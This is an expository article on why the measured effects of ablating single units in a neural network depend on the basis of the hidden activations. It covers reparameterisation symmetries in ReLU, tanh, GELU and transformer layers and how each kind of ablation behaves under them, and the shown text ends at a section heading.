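# Why the results of lesioning single units in a neural network can depend on the choice of basis

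## Units, lesions and bases

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. To learn what one part of a trained network contributes, researchers often disable that part and measure how the network's behaviour changes. This is called a lesion, a term from the study of brain damage, though most machine-learning papers call it ablation. The simplest lesion disables one number in one layer, such as "unit 5".

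Two networks can produce the same output for every input even if the activations inside one are a reordered, rescaled or rotated version of those inside the other, provided the surrounding weights compensate. The two networks then represent their internal activity in different bases. Disabling unit 5 can have different effects in the two networks, so the result of a lesion can depend on the basis.

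### One hidden layer

The smallest network in which this happens has a single hidden layer between input and output:

h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

y = W₂h + b₂

The vector x is the input and y is the output. W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are vectors of constants called biases. Training adjusts all four to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from the desired ones. The entries of W₁x + b₁ are the preactivations. The activation function σ acts on each of them separately to give the activations, which form the vector h. Common choices for σ are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, and tanh, which maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. A network without σ is a linear network, which is too weak for most practical work but has algebra that is easy to follow.

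A unit is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector. Unit i has activation hᵢ, which depends on the input. Its incoming weights form row i of W₁, and its outgoing weights form column i of W₂. A unit is usually called a neuron if it directly follows an elementwise activation function, as the units here do. Large networks also contain vectors that do not follow such a function, and the coordinates of those vectors are units but not neurons.

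The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) uses the same two-layer network and points out that a deeper network inherits the symmetries of each adjacent pair of its layers. Much of what holds for the two-layer network therefore also holds for deeper ones.

### What a lesion does and what researchers measure

Lesioning unit i means running the network as usual up to h, replacing hᵢ with another value, and continuing the computation from there. Common forms of lesioning differ in the value they substitute.

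| Lesion | What takes the place of hᵢ on input x |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average of hᵢ over a dataset |
| Resampling | the value hᵢ has on another, randomly drawn input |
| Clamping | a fixed constant c |
| Added noise | hᵢ itself plus a random number |

Zero and mean ablation are two kinds of clamping. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) tests clamping a neuron to the value it takes most often over a dataset. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, search for the constant that least reduces the network's performance. They also distinguish total lesions, in which the replacement is statistically independent of the input, from partial ones. Adding noise is a partial lesion because some of the original value still gets through.

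The damage from a lesion depends a good deal on the value that replaces the original activation. Li and Janson tested the small language model GPT-2 on sentences that it should complete with the right person's name, and lesioned whole components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) rather than single units. For the median component, the best constant caused only 11.1% of the damage caused by zero ablation, 17.7% of that caused by resampling and 33.0% of that caused by mean ablation. They argue that a lesion deletes information about the input and may also feed the later layers a value that suggests a different input or is inconsistent with the intact activations. They call the second effect spoofing, and by their figures it accounts for most of the damage that the older methods measure. Mean ablation can also do more damage than zero ablation, as Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018)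 found for units of image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*.

Some researchers edit weights instead of activations. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, set all of a unit's incoming weights to zero. Their small network uses ReLU and has no biases, so this edit makes the unit's activation zero on every input, which is equivalent to zero ablation. In a network with biases, the same edit would instead clamp the unit to the constant σ(bᵢ), where bᵢ is the unit's entry in b₁.

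After lesioning a unit, researchers compare the network with its intact version. They may compare the loss, the accuracy over a whole test set, the accuracy on one class of inputs, or a single output, such as the score a language model gives to one word. A unit's apparent importance can differ considerably between these measures. Meyes and colleagues lesioned a network that classifies handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy and has 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing unit 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and accuracy on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 by more than 80 points. Removing unit 6 lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 points. Removing unit 19 lowered it by 11.6 points, mainly through errors on the digit 1. Removing unit 3 lowered it by 25.4 points but improved accuracy on the digit 5.

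A drop in accuracy also needs a baseline for comparison, since removing any part of a network is likely to do some harm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zero-ablate a chosen set of components and, separately, a random set of the same size and mix of types. They define necessity as the accuracy after the random ablation minus the accuracy after the chosen one, divided by the intact network's accuracy.

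Brain researchers have long treated the loss of an ability after local damage as evidence that the damaged tissue is necessary for that ability, and have used this inference to locate functions in the brain. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) traces the same practice in artificial networks to small models from 1991. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) describe the stronger form of the inference, the double dissociation. If damage to region i impairs behaviour X but spares Y, and damage to region j impairs Y but spares X, the researcher concludes that i serves X and j serves Y independently. Meyes and colleagues reason in a similar way when they take unit 19 to represent features of the digit 1 almost exclusively.

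### A unit lesion as the removal of a direction

The activations of a hidden layer with two units can be plotted on a plane, with h₁ on the horizontal axis and h₂ on the vertical axis. Each input gives one point. For example, one input might give the point h = (4, 2).

Those two numbers describe the point relative to a particular pair of axes. If we turn the axes 45 degrees anticlockwise, so that the first points up and to the right and the second up and to the left, the point's coordinates become about (4.24, −1.41). The point has not moved, and its distance from the origin is the same. The directions of the axes form a basis, which is a set of as many vectors as the space has dimensions, chosen so that every point is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weights are the point's coordinates. A change of basis replaces one set of vectors with another, and an invertible matrix M turns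 the old coordinates h into the new coordinates Mh. If M is a rotation, which here includes reflections, lengths and angles stay the same.

The units of a layer correspond to the standard basis e₁, e₂, and so on, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Zero ablation of unit 1 slides every point horizontally until it sits on the vertical axis, and (4, 2) ends up at (0, 2). For unit i in a layer of any size, the lesion is

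h → (I − eᵢeᵢᵀ)h

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and the raised T turns a column into a row. The formula works from right to left. The product eᵢᵀh picks out the number hᵢ. Multiplying it by eᵢ gives a vector of that length along axis i, and subtracting this vector from h leaves every other coordinate as it was. Matrices of this kind are projectors: applying one twice has the same effect as applying it once. In the one-hidden-layer network the damage to the output follows at once. The output changes by −hᵢW₂eᵢ, which is the lost activation times column i of W₂. Clamping the unit to a constant c adds ceᵢ after the projection, and the output then changes by (c − hᵢ)W₂eᵢ.

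A lesion can remove any direction from the activations, including one that is not an axis. For any vector v of length one, the matrix I − vvᵀ removes the component of the activations along v. If v is the first of the rotated axes, (1, 1)/√2, the point (4, 2) moves to (1, −1), whereas zeroing one of the units would move it to (0, 2) or (4, 0). Morcos and colleagues use "single directions" to mean either units or linear combinations of units, and they describe a unit lesion as the removal of a "coordinate-aligned" direction. A unit lesion is thus one member of a continuous family, and the axes count as a privileged basis only if some further fact about the architecture, the training or the data singles them out.

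### The same function with different activations

The network's function is the rule that takes each input x to its output y. Its parameters are the numbers in W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂, and its internal activations are the values of h, one vector for each input. The parameters determine both the function and the activations, but many different combinations of parameters and activations are consistent with the same function.

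A function-preserving reparameterisation changes a network's parameters without changing its output on any possible input, whether or not that input is in a test set. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, writes it as a transformation T of the parameters θ such that the networks with parameters θ and T(θ) have the same output for all x.

Renumbering the hidden units is the plainest example. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) works it through for a network without biases. Let P be a permutation matrix, one that only reorders coordinates. Replace W₁ by PW₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ. Because σ treats every coordinate alike, it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it, so

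W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

The last step uses the fact that Pᵀ undoes P. What was unit 5 may now be unit 9, but the network gives the same output for every input. The activation function determines which other changes of hidden coordinates the weights can absorb. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works these out using groups of transformations. Such changes are also made in practice. Kim lists several compression methods that rescale or rotate a network's internal coordinates, without changing its function, before they round or delete anything.

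Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, define two terms for how quantities computed from the parameters behave under function-preserving reparameterisations. A number is invariant under a set of these reparameterisations if none of them changes it. The loss, for example, is invariant because it depends only on the outputs. A matrix is equivariant if it changes by a known rule that follows from the reparameterisation.

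Applied to lesions, the idea looks like this. Suppose a reparameterisation turns the activations h into Mh and the outgoing weights W₂ into W₂M⁻¹, and suppose a researcher lesions the first network by multiplying h by some matrix Q. The lesion that does the same job in the second network is MQM⁻¹, because

W₂M⁻¹ · MQM⁻¹ · Mh = W₂Qh

Suppose two networks have the same activations in different coordinates, with the weights adjusted to match, and the matrix M converts the first network's coordinates to the second's. A result that differs between the two networks is basis-dependent. A rule for choosing lesions is equivariant if, whenever it picks the lesion Q in the first network, it picks MQM⁻¹ in the second. The lesion then has the same effect on the output in both networks. If M only renumbers the units, "zero-ablate the unit with the highest average activation" is an equivariant rule (leaving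 ties aside), since each unit keeps its average when its number changes, but "zero-ablate unit 5" is not, since unit 5 may be a different unit in the second network.

After renumbering, a researcher could still find the same unit under its new number. This is harder after a rotation. For example, suppose two linear networks each have two inputs, two hidden units, one output and no biases. In network A, the hidden units copy the inputs and the output is their sum, y = h₁ + h₂. Network B is network A after the 45-degree turn of the axes. Its first unit holds (x₁ + x₂)/√2, its second holds (x₂ − x₁)/√2, and its output is √2 times the first unit. Both networks add their two inputs, so both give 6 on the input (4, 2). Zero-ablating unit 1 reduces A's output to 2 and B's to 0. Zero-ablating unit 2 instead reduces A's output to 4 and leaves B's at 6. A researcher who lesioned only A would report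 that both units contribute to the output, while one who lesioned only B would report that only unit 1 does.

Kim proves that such discrepancies can be arbitrarily large. The theorem concerns two successive weight matrices with no activation function between them, joined by a hidden layer of at least two units, none of them redundant. Changing the basis of the hidden layer leaves the product of the two matrices unchanged, but it can alter the effect of deleting a given coordinate. Depending on the basis, the deletion can change the product by any amount from its smallest nonzero singular value upwards. This value is the smallest factor by which the product stretches any vector perpendicular to all those it maps to zero.

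Recent papers nearly all agree with Pal and Rai that a quantity belongs to the parameters, not the learned function, if it changes under an exact function-preserving transformation. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) makes this a condition on measurements of hidden activations: a statistic interpreted as a property of the function must be the same in every equivalent network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) summarises the position of Barbiero and colleagues, who go further and attribute any such difference between explanations to the interpreter's choice of representation. The same paper objects that their framework does not yet explain how a violation of this kind makes an actual interpretability method fail.

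Lesioning unit 1 reduces network B's output to 0, and anyone can repeat the measurement. The same lesion gives a different result in network A, although A and B have the same function, so the difference cannot be a fact about that function. It may reflect how each network carries out its computation, or only the coordinates in which its activations are written.

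## Changes of parameters that leave the function unchanged

Renumbering the units of a layer and rotating a linear layer are two cases of one rule. Let z = W₁x + b₁ be the preactivations of the hidden layer, and let A be an invertible matrix. Replacing W₁ with AW₁ and b₁ with Ab₁ changes the preactivations from z to Az. The next layer can undo this exactly if there is an invertible matrix φ(A) such that

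σ(Az) = φ(A)σ(z) for every z

because replacing W₂ with W₂φ(A)⁻¹ then restores the old output:

W₂φ(A)⁻¹σ(Az) + b₂ = W₂φ(A)⁻¹φ(A)σ(z) + b₂ = W₂σ(z) + b₂

The activations change from h to φ(A)h. Godfrey and colleagues define the intertwiner group of the activation function σ as the invertible matrices A that satisfy σ(Az) = φ(A)σ(z) for every z, and they show how to compute φ(A). Setting z to each standard basis vector in turn gives σ(A) = φ(A)σ(I), where σ acts on every entry, so φ(A) = σ(A)σ(I)⁻¹ whenever σ(I) is invertible. A and φ(A) can differ. For example, if σ squares its input, doubling a unit's preactivation multiplies its activation by four, so its outgoing weights must be divided by four to leave the function unchanged. In a deeper network, each hidden layer can have its own matrix, and the weights between the first two hidden layers become A₂W₂φ(A₁)⁻¹.

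### Elementwise activation functions

Every permutation matrix P meets the condition for every elementwise activation function, with φ(P) = P. In a linear layer, σ is the identity, so every invertible matrix meets the condition. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes such a change in a two-layer linear network as redistributing processing between the two weight matrices.

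For a nonlinear activation function, no matrix that mixes units can meet the condition. Godfrey and colleagues prove this for any σ that is neither constant nor linear and has a derivative everywhere except at finitely many points. Write B for φ(A), and differentiate coordinate i of σ(Az) = Bσ(z) with respect to zⱼ:

σ′(aᵢ₁z₁ + aᵢ₂z₂ + …) aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ σ′(zⱼ)

If row i of A had two nonzero entries, aᵢⱼ and aᵢₖ, then varying zₖ with zⱼ fixed would change the left side but not the right, because σ′ is not constant. Each row of A therefore has exactly one nonzero entry. These entries lie in different columns because A is invertible. So A is a monomial matrix, meaning a permutation matrix times an invertible diagonal matrix, which reorders and rescales coordinates without mixing them.

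The permitted rescalings depend on σ. For a single neuron, the condition is σ(az) = bσ(z). With ReLU, it holds for every positive a, with b = a. For example, a neuron with an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2 can have weights of 30 and 0.2 instead, provided its bias is also multiplied by ten. A negative a fails because the neuron would become active on inputs for which its output used to be zero. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, permits the same rescalings.

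The loss is the same at all these scales. As Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024) discuss in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, this constrains gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. In a network without biases, gradient flow does not change the sum of a neuron's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. The neuron's final scale therefore depends on its initial weights.

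Flipping the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). No other rescaling does. If tanh(az) = b tanh(z) for all z and a is positive, then b = 1, because tanh(az) and tanh(z) both approach 1 as z grows. It follows that a = 1.

For the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the condition as stated permits only permutations, but the sigmoid has another symmetry that the condition does not cover. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the output stays the same if we flip the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights and add its old outgoing weights to b₂. This changes the neuron's activation from h to 1 − h, which multiplying by a matrix cannot do. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) also notes that the sigmoid has invariances beyond the ones it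 catalogues.

Godfrey and colleagues compared the effects of monomial matrices and rotations on a small image classifier. They transformed the preactivations of one layer, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The network recovered much more of its accuracy after a random permutation and positive rescaling than after a random rotation. This is expected from the theorem for ReLU, since no choice of W₂ can reverse the rotation on all inputs.

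### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector called the residual stream for each token (a word or part of a word). Attention and feed-forward blocks alternately read this vector and add their output to it.

A feed-forward block is a network with one hidden layer, and its activation function is often GELU, a smooth curve close to ReLU. Because GELU is nonlinear, no change of weights that mixes neurons can leave the block's function exactly unchanged. Rescaling a neuron would require constants a and b such that GELU(az) = b GELU(z) for every z. Since GELU(z) approaches z for large positive z and 0 for large negative z, a must be positive and b must equal a. The curved part in between then satisfies the equation only when a is 1, which means no rescaling at all. The only changes left are permutations of the neurons.

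Many newer models instead use gated units, whose activation is the product of σ(g·x) and u·x, where g and u are separate incoming weights. Multiplying u by any nonzero number and dividing the outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so gated units can be rescaled by negative as well as positive numbers, but they cannot be rotated. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which describes a way to find bases that make language models easier to compress, notes that the weights cannot fully absorb a rotation of the feed-forward activations.

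An attention head's parameters can be changed in more ways without changing its function. For each token, the head computes a query q, a key k and a value v by multiplying the residual stream by three weight matrices. The score between two tokens is qᵀk, the dot product of one token's query and the other's key. The head turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, averages the values with these weights, and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O. Queries, keys and values are not direct outputs of an elementwise activation function.

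Take any invertible matrix U, and change the weights so that q becomes Uq and k becomes (Uᵀ)⁻¹k. The scores stay the same:

(Uq)ᵀ(Uᵀ)⁻¹k = qᵀUᵀ(Uᵀ)⁻¹k = qᵀk

For the values, replacing v with Vv and W_O with W_OV⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged for any invertible matrix V, because averaging vectors and then multiplying by V gives the same result as multiplying first. Zhao and colleagues list both changes, along with reordering whole heads.

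*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui et al., 2026) restates a theorem that an attention layer has no further symmetries if all of its weight matrices have the maximum rank that the head size allows and no two heads have the same product of query and key weights. Tran and colleagues point out that almost all parameter settings satisfy both conditions.

Rotary position embeddings, which many language models use to represent word order, restrict the matrices U that can be applied to the queries and keys without changing the scores. They rotate successive pairs of coordinates by angles that depend on the token's position. The score becomes qᵀRk, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens. U now cancels only if it commutes with every such R. Tran and colleagues show that this leaves only matrices that rotate and scale each pair of coordinates separately. In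 a head with 128 dimensions, the number of free parameters in U falls from 16,384 to 128. Rotary embeddings do not restrict V, since R does not act on the values. If several query heads share the same keys and values, as in grouped-query attention, they must also share one V.

The residual stream has its own symmetry group because each block reads it through a normalisation step. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. A rotation R does not change the vector's length, so without the gains RMSNorm(Rx) = R·RMSNorm(x), as *ARO* (2026) notes. The gains can break this equality because they scale each coordinate separately. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) keeps the gains in place and works only with reorderings and sign flips. But multiplying each column of the next weight matrix by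 the corresponding gain, then setting the gains to 1, leaves the function unchanged and makes every rotation available. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that the rotations remain symmetries because the normalisation is followed by a weight matrix rather than an elementwise activation function.

To rotate the residual stream by R, we replace every matrix W that writes to it with RW, and every matrix W that reads from it with WRᵀ. These matrices include the table that turns tokens into vectors and the matrix that produces the final scores. Any biases added to the stream must also be multiplied by R. All blocks must use the same R because they add their outputs to the same vector. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) shows that each block could have its own rotation if the architecture included an extra rotation in each connection that carries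 the stream past a block.

LayerNorm, an older normalisation step, also subtracts the average of the coordinates from each coordinate, which removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). Once the gains are folded in, the available rotations are those that leave that all-ones vector fixed. They still mix units, but in a space with one dimension fewer. Because the subtraction is linear, it can also be folded into the matrices that write to the stream. LayerNorm then does the same as RMSNorm, and all rotations become available.

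| Layer | Symmetry group | Does it mix units? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | all invertible matrices | yes |
| ReLU or leaky ReLU neurons | permutations and positive rescalings | no |
| Tanh neurons | permutations and sign flips | no |
| GELU neurons | permutations | no |
| Gated feed-forward units | permutations and nonzero rescalings | no |
| Queries and keys in a head | all invertible matrices, with opposite changes to queries and keys | yes |
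| Queries and keys with rotary embeddings | a rotation and a scaling of each pair | yes, within pairs |
| Values in a head | all invertible matrices | yes |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains folded in | all rotations | yes |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm, gains folded in | rotations that keep the all-ones vector in place | yes |

### Changes in the number of units

A network can also gain or lose units without changing its function. Unit splitting replaces one unit with several copies that have the same incoming weights and bias, and whose outgoing weights sum to the original's. If a unit has an outgoing weight of 6, its two copies could have weights of 4 and 2, or of 10 and −4. Each copy has the same activation as the original on every input, so together they contribute what the original did.

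We can also add a unit with any incoming weights if its outgoing weights are zero. Or we can add a group of units that share their incoming weights and bias and have outgoing weights that sum to zero, so that their effects on the next layer cancel. Şimşek and colleagues call both kinds "zero-type" neurons. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) finds that splitting units and adding zero-type units together give every way of widening a layer that preserves the network's function for arbitrary activation functions. In its example, a layer with two units gains a cancelling pair with four free parameters. Two set the incoming weights that the pair shares, and two set the outgoing weights, which are equal and opposite for the two units.

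If a layer has no redundant units and permutations are its only symmetry, its equivalent versions are separate points in parameter space. With one extra unit, a continuous path can lead from one ordering to another without changing the function. The extra unit, with zero outgoing weights, first takes on the incoming weights of unit 1. The outgoing weights then shift gradually from unit 1 to the copy, which leaves unit 1 free to take over another unit's role. Halfway through this shift, the two units share a contribution that unit 1 made alone at the start.

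Training can produce redundant units of this kind. Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 networks, each with ten hidden neurons, on data generated by a network with four. All 50 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶, and each of their 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of one of the original four or zero-type. Of the zero-type neurons, 34 had zero outgoing weight and 54 belonged to cancelling pairs. The task was small and artificial, and the networks could solve it perfectly, so we cannot infer from it how common exact copies are in large models.

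### What the function reveals about the parameters

The changes described so far are all constructions, and there could be others. *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2019) describes the pattern that theorems on this question follow: the function determines the parameters up to symmetries of the activation function, provided the network meets certain conditions that exclude special cases.

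Sussmann proved the classic result in 1992 for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Farrugia-Roberts (2023) states it for networks with one input and one output in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*. A network is reducible if a hidden neuron has a zero incoming or outgoing weight, or if two hidden neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, possibly with both signs reversed. These conditions hold exactly when a network with fewer hidden neurons could compute the same function. Two irreducible networks compute the same function if and only if permutations and sign flips of the hidden neurons turn one into the other. An irreducible network with 20 hidden neurons therefore has 20! × 2²⁰ equivalent versions, or about 2.6 × 10²⁴.

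Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that tests whether two reducible networks are equivalent. It merges or removes redundant neurons, flips signs until the remaining incoming weights are positive, and sorts the neurons. Two networks are equivalent exactly when they end up with the same parameters.

Fefferman and Markel extended the uniqueness result to deeper tanh networks in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*. They assume that all weights and biases are nonzero, that no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value, and that certain ratios of weights are not fractions with denominators below a set bound. They say these assumptions are more than sufficient.

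*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) considers two deep ReLU networks with the same number of layers and the same layer widths. It proves that if the networks agree on a set of inputs, and the parameters and that set satisfy a certain condition, then their parameters differ only by permutations and positive rescalings. A ReLU network's function is made of flat pieces and bends where a neuron's preactivation changes sign. The location of the bend gives information about that neuron's incoming weights and bias, which the proof uses to recover the parameters one layer at a time.

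Bona-Pellissier and colleagues also review earlier results with other conditions. One guarantees that, for networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, at least some parameter settings are unique up to the two symmetries. Another requires the boundary where each neuron switches on to cross the boundaries of all neurons in the neighbouring layers. A third shows that the parameters of a network with "twin" neurons, such as two copies of one neuron, are never unique in this sense.

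Trained networks may violate several of these conditions. Feed-forward blocks in transformers usually widen before they narrow, so the result about widths does not cover them. Pruning sets weights to exactly zero, a case that Fefferman and Markel exclude. Farrugia-Roberts points out that reducible networks are vanishingly rare among random parameter settings, but trained parameters are not random, and training may favour simpler solutions.

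A ReLU neuron that never switches between active and inactive is another exception. Consider two neurons in the second hidden layer whose incoming weights and biases are all positive. The first hidden layer's outputs are never negative, so both neurons stay active on every input and behave as linear units. We can replace the first neuron's activation with the sum of the two and have the next layer subtract the second neuron's activation from that sum. This mixes two ReLU neurons while leaving the function unchanged. The absorption condition does not include this change because the condition must hold for every preactivation z, including values that never occur in this network.

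### Agreement on a dataset

The networks discussed above agree on every possible input. Researchers can only compare outputs on the inputs they have, and networks that agree on those may differ on others. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are equal in every example of a dataset. The functions x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ then agree on the whole dataset, but on the input (1, 0) they give 1 and 2.

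In a linear network, applying invertible matrices to the weights of one solution generally does not produce every solution that agrees with it on a training set. Braun and colleagues divide the input space into directions that matter for the task, directions that occur in the data but do not matter for the task, and directions that never occur in the data. Weights applied to the directions that never occur can change without affecting any training output. Even with all training outputs fixed, the hidden activations can take almost any form. In one example, they choose weights that arrange the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant.

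More parameter changes also leave a ReLU network's function unchanged on a dataset than on all inputs. If two neurons are active on every example, any invertible matrix can mix them without changing the network's outputs on the dataset, provided their biases rise enough to keep both active and the next layer's weights and bias compensate.

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes structural symmetries, which hold on all inputs, from approximate ones that hold only on the inputs a layer receives. It studies networks whose design removes the permutation symmetry, for example by fixing some weights at random values. If the data vary in only a few directions, the neurons may still be able to swap roles. For example, a neuron with no connection to one pixel can often recover that pixel's value from correlated pixels. But some of these swaps require larger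 weights, so training may still favour one assignment of roles to neurons.

If the condition in the theorem by Bona-Pellissier and colleagues holds, two ReLU networks that agree exactly on the theorem's limited set of inputs have equivalent parameters and therefore agree on every input. Near agreement is not enough to establish this equivalence. The paper cites a proof that networks can come arbitrarily close to the zero function on every input while all the parameter settings that produce them grow without limit.

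Networks trained separately on the same task usually agree only approximately, and the exact symmetries do not fully account for their differences. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another through a matrix that could only reorder and positively rescale channels (groups of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image). At most layers, accuracy fell by less than about 10%. The drop was noticeably smaller with an unrestricted matrix, and they take this as further evidence that the neurons of separately trained networks are not simply permutations of each other.

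## What a unit lesion removes after each change

Suppose networks A and B compute the same function with different hidden coordinates. A has activations h and outgoing weights W₂, and B has activations Mh and outgoing weights W₂M⁻¹. Zero-ablating unit i of B multiplies Mh by I − eᵢeᵢᵀ before the outgoing weights act. Leaving out the bias b₂, which is the same in both networks, B's output becomes

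W₂M⁻¹(I − eᵢeᵢᵀ)Mh = W₂(I − M⁻¹eᵢeᵢᵀM)h

The right-hand side contains only A's activations and outgoing weights, so it describes the intervention on A that has the same effect as lesioning unit i of B. If M is the identity matrix, this intervention is the same as lesioning unit i of A.

The product eᵢᵀM is row i of M, which we can write as rᵢᵀ. The product M⁻¹eᵢ is column i of M⁻¹, which we can write as dᵢ. The lesion changes the output by

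−(rᵢᵀh)W₂dᵢ

The number rᵢᵀh is the activation of B's unit i, and dᵢ is the direction in which the lesion moves A's activation vector. The vectors rᵢ and dᵢ need not be parallel. Because MM⁻¹ = I, dᵢ is perpendicular to every row of M except row i, so it depends on the rows that define all the other units.

Two units can have the same activation on every input and still have different lesion effects. Suppose a linear network A has units h₁ and h₂ and output y = h₁ + h₂. Network B has units h₁ and h₁ + εh₂, where ε ≠ 0, and computes the same output with outgoing weights 1 − 1/ε and 1/ε. Lesioning unit 1 in A removes h₁ from the output. In B with ε = 1, unit 1 has an outgoing weight of 0, so lesioning it does nothing. With ε = 0.01, its outgoing weight is −99, so lesioning it adds 99h₁ to the output.

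This also explains why, in Kim's theorem, the effect of deleting a hidden coordinate has a lower limit but no upper limit. If no coordinate is redundant, deleting one lowers the rank of the product of the two weight matrices by one. Every matrix of lower rank differs from that product by at least the product's smallest nonzero singular value. The effect has no upper limit because the entries of dᵢ grow without bound as the rows of M become closer to parallel, which happens as ε shrinks.

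Other lesions replace the unit's activation with some value v instead of zero. The output then changes by (v − rᵢᵀh)W₂dᵢ. For mean ablation, v is rᵢᵀμ, where μ is the average of h over the dataset.

### Reordering and rescaling

If M is a permutation matrix that moves A's unit j to position i, then rᵢ and dᵢ both equal eⱼ, so lesioning B's unit i has the same effect as lesioning A's unit j. The two networks have the same list of lesion effects in a different order, so the largest effect, the average effect and the number of units whose effect exceeds some threshold stay the same. Only statements that identify a unit by its number change. For example, averaging the effect of "unit 5" over several separately trained networks would average over unrelated units.

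A rescaling multiplies unit i's activation by a nonzero number s and divides its outgoing weights by s. Then rᵢ = seᵢ and dᵢ = eᵢ/s. The two factors cancel in the product dᵢrᵢᵀ, so zero ablation has the same effect at every scale. So do mean ablation, resampling from another input, and replacement with the optimal constants of Li and Janson, because the replacement value is also multiplied by s. Setting a ReLU neuron's incoming weights to zero and keeping its bias clamps the neuron to ReLU(bᵢ). A positive rescaling multiplies this value by s too, so the effect of this lesion is also unchanged.

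By contrast, the effect of clamping a unit to a fixed nonzero constant depends on the unit's scale, because the constant is a different fraction of the unit's activation at each scale. Consider a unit with activation 3 and outgoing weight 2, which contributes 6 to the output. Clamping it to 1 reduces the contribution to 2. If we scale the unit up by 10, its activation is 30, its outgoing weight is 0.2 and it still contributes 6, but clamping it to 1 reduces the contribution to 0.2. If we instead scale the original unit down by 100, its activation is 0.03 and its outgoing weight is 200, and clamping it to 1 raises the contribution from 6 to 200.

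Added noise has the same problem. Noise with variance v in a unit with outgoing weights w adds v‖w‖² to the total variance of the outputs, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Rescaling the unit by s divides its outgoing weights by s, so the same noise then adds v‖w‖²/s². Scaling a unit up by 10 therefore cuts the variance the noise adds 100-fold. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which presents a theory of explaining networks through interventions, lists four common ablations. Of these, only added noise depends on a unit's scale.

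Morcos and colleagues avoided this dependence by matching the noise in each unit to the variance of that unit's activations across the training set, so the noise also grows with s. However, a rotation generally changes the effect of this matched noise, because the rotation redistributes the variance among the units. A rotation does not change the effect of independent Gaussian noise with equal variance in every unit of a layer, because that noise has the same distribution in every direction.

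Networks that compute the same function can also differ in how well they tolerate noise in their weights. Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits, then made altered versions with exactly the same outputs by rescaling neurons, duplicating neurons, or adding neurons with zero outgoing weights. As they added more noise to the weights, test error rose faster in the altered versions than in the originals. It rose more slowly in the versions with duplicated neurons than in the other two kinds, because noise in the copies partly averages out.

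Zero ablation can give different results in two sigmoid networks that compute the same function, because a neuron's activation can change from h to 1 − h without affecting the function. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.95 and an outgoing weight of 4. Zero-ablating it lowers the output by 3.8. In the equivalent network, its activation is 0.05 and its outgoing weight is −4, so zero ablation raises the output by 0.2. Mean ablation gives the same result in both networks, because the neuron's average changes from μ to 1 − μ along with its activation.

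*Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) describes a related case in which a neuron's incoming weights are all zero. The neuron's activation is the same on every input, so it carries no information about the input, and the next layer's bias can cancel its contribution. Zero-ablating the neuron still shifts the output by a constant, while mean-ablating it changes nothing.

### Choosing units by the size of their activations

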